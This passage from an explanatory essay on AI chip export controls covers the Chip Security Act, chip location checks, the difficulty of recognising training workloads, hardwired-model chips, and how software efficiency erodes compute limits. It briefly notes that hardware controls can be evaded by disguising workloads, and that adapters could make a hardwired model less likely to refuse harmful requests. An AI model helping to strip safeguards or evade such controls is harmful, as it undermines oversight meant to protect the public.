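The Chip Security Act wouldn't require any of these methods in particular. The House committee version of March 2026 defines a "chip security mechanism" as anything from hardware or software features to periodic inspections. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill 42–0, and that it requires neither location tracking nor remote shut-off. The Commerce Department would have a year to set the requirements.

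*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. If the department scheduled inspections in advance, it could satisfy the law without making smuggling much harder.

Nvidia may have been more confident about tracking in private than its industry group was in public. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia didn't confirm this, but two weeks later it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many customers. So location checks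 look feasible, but licences and usage limits are much less certain.

### Why it is hard to recognise an algorithm

A regulator might prefer to restrict only certain uses, such as training a very large model. This is much harder than locating a chip, because a matrix instruction does the same thing whatever the numbers represent. The November rule, for example, exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, but these use the same kinds of matrix multiplication as a language model. The exemption therefore depends on information about the customer, not on anything the chip can measure directly.

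Training leaves some traces in a chip's activity. A chip that trains a network runs each layer forwards and backwards, and large groups of chips regularly exchange the corrections to the weights. By contrast, a chip that generates text for a few users spends most of its time reading weights from memory. Software could identify ordinary workloads quite well from these patterns, as long as nobody tries to disguise them.

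A programmer can disguise a workload in many ways, because very different programs can compute the same function. Counting the bits in a word can take 320 instructions or 12, and Mamba-2 turned a step-by-step calculation into a matrix product. Mathematicians proved in the 1950s that no general method can determine what every possible program computes. A regulator doesn't need a perfect method, but will have to update any detector that looks for known patterns as algorithms change.

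Nvidia has tried something similar with cryptocurrency. In 2021, miners were buying up its graphics cards, so it released a card that was supposed to recognise Ethereum's mining algorithm and run it at about half speed. Nvidia soon mistakenly published a test version of its software that removed the limit, and by 2022 mining programs could avoid it completely. Ethereum's was a single, fixed, public algorithm, so it should have been easier to recognise than a whole family of training methods. But Nvidia was only trying to make the cards less attractive to miners, and a mechanism backed by secure hardware might last longer.

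Another approach is to have developers prove what they did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat short parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. Inspectors wouldn't have to recognise an unknown program, but they would need access to enough chips to be sure that the developer hadn't left some out.

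### Security, privacy and trade

The main security objection is that a remote control for chips would be valuable to attackers. If a government could switch off data centres, anyone who stole its keys could do the same, possibly to one serving hospitals or banks. Nvidia argued against built-in shut-off switches on these grounds in 2025. The objection is much weaker for location checks, which only require the chip to respond to a query. But these checks still need secret keys and trusted software, and a fault in either could affect every chip of the same design.

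Privacy depends on how much a check reveals. A chip's location to within 20 miles reveals little about its owner's business, but a detailed record of usage could show when a company is training a new model and how large the model is. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power. A chip could reduce the privacy risk by reporting only whether its owner had exceeded a limit, but the regulator would have to trust that report.

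Foreign customers may also avoid chips that report to a US company or government. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shut-off features in the H20, but Nvidia said the chip had no such features. The bank Jefferies estimates that the new remote-access rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Both could be right about different periods, since other customers can make up for the lost sales only while the chips are in short supply.

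### A model that nobody can retrain

Fixed-function chips avoid the problem of recognising an algorithm. An exporter that sells HC1 knows that the buyer will run Llama 3.1 8B on it, possibly with a small adapter, but nothing much larger. The buyer can't use it to train a new model. A government could in principle allow free trade in chips that contain tested models and keep strict controls on programmable ones.

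Inspectors could also examine a hardwired model before a factory makes the masks for its chip. Every chip made from those masks contains the same weights, whereas a developer running a model in software might show inspectors one set of weights and run another.

But this permanence makes mistakes harder to correct. If researchers discover after the sale that a model gives dangerous instructions, its developer can't correct or delete the weights in the chip. A company that runs a model on its own GPUs can replace it the same day. With hardwired chips, someone would have to find every card and persuade its owner to give it up.

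Adapters might let a developer correct some faults, but only if owners install the correction. An owner could also use an adapter to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A chip could accept only adapters signed by the manufacturer, but that would again require protecting secret keys.

A chip that can't train models can still generate text for training them on other chips. At 17,000 tokens a second, a single HC1 could generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day. Text from a small model like Llama 3.1 8B has limited value as training data, but text from a chip with a much stronger model would be more useful.

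Hardwired chips are therefore better at limiting what buyers can do than at keeping a model under its developer's control. They suit models that are harmless enough to release permanently. If a model might turn out to be dangerous, keeping its weights on programmable hardware that the developer or a regulator can reach would be safer.

### How better software weakens every limit

Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A group of chips just below the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP can do 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 16 bits. If training uses 40 percent of that speed, the group can do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

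A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, is then out of reach within 90 days. It would take more than a year. But if better software reduces the computation needed for an equally good model, the same chips will eventually be able to train it in time. The table uses three of the estimates of yearly software progress discussed earlier:

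| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the chips can match a 10²⁵-operation model | Years until they can match a 10²⁶-operation model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 6 times | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the largest software gains appear only in large training runs, so these times may be too short for a small group of chips. A developer that can train its model on a stronger model's answers may need less time.

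The government could lower the limit every year to compensate. With a threefold gain each year, a limit of 12 million TPP would have to fall to 4 million after one year and 440,000 after three. The last figure equals 28 H100s, fewer than four ordinary eight-GPU servers contain. A limit that low would affect many small companies and university laboratories, and officials would have far more customers to check.

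Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) reply in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the largest developers benefit from the same improvements. They distinguish an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from the computation they already have. Large developers therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and they have moved further ahead by the time others reach it.

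Suppose a capability needs 1,000 units of computation with today's software. One developer has 100 units and another has 10, and software efficiency triples every year. The larger developer reaches the capability after 2.1 years and the smaller one after 4.2. At 4.2 years, the larger one can train a model that would need 10,000 units with today's software.

The larger developer keeps its tenfold advantage in computation, but its lead in time depends on how fast software improves. If software improves threefold each year, the lead is 2.1 years, and if it improves tenfold, the lead is one year. Faster progress therefore gives governments less time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads.

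That lead helps only if someone uses it. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend that large developers test their models for new dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that governments can prepare defences before those capabilities become widely available. A capability that is dangerous in itself, such as help with making a weapon, remains dangerous when a smaller developer reaches it, however far ahead the leaders are. Limiting chips can delay smaller developers from reaching it, but can't prevent them from doing so as long as software keeps improving.
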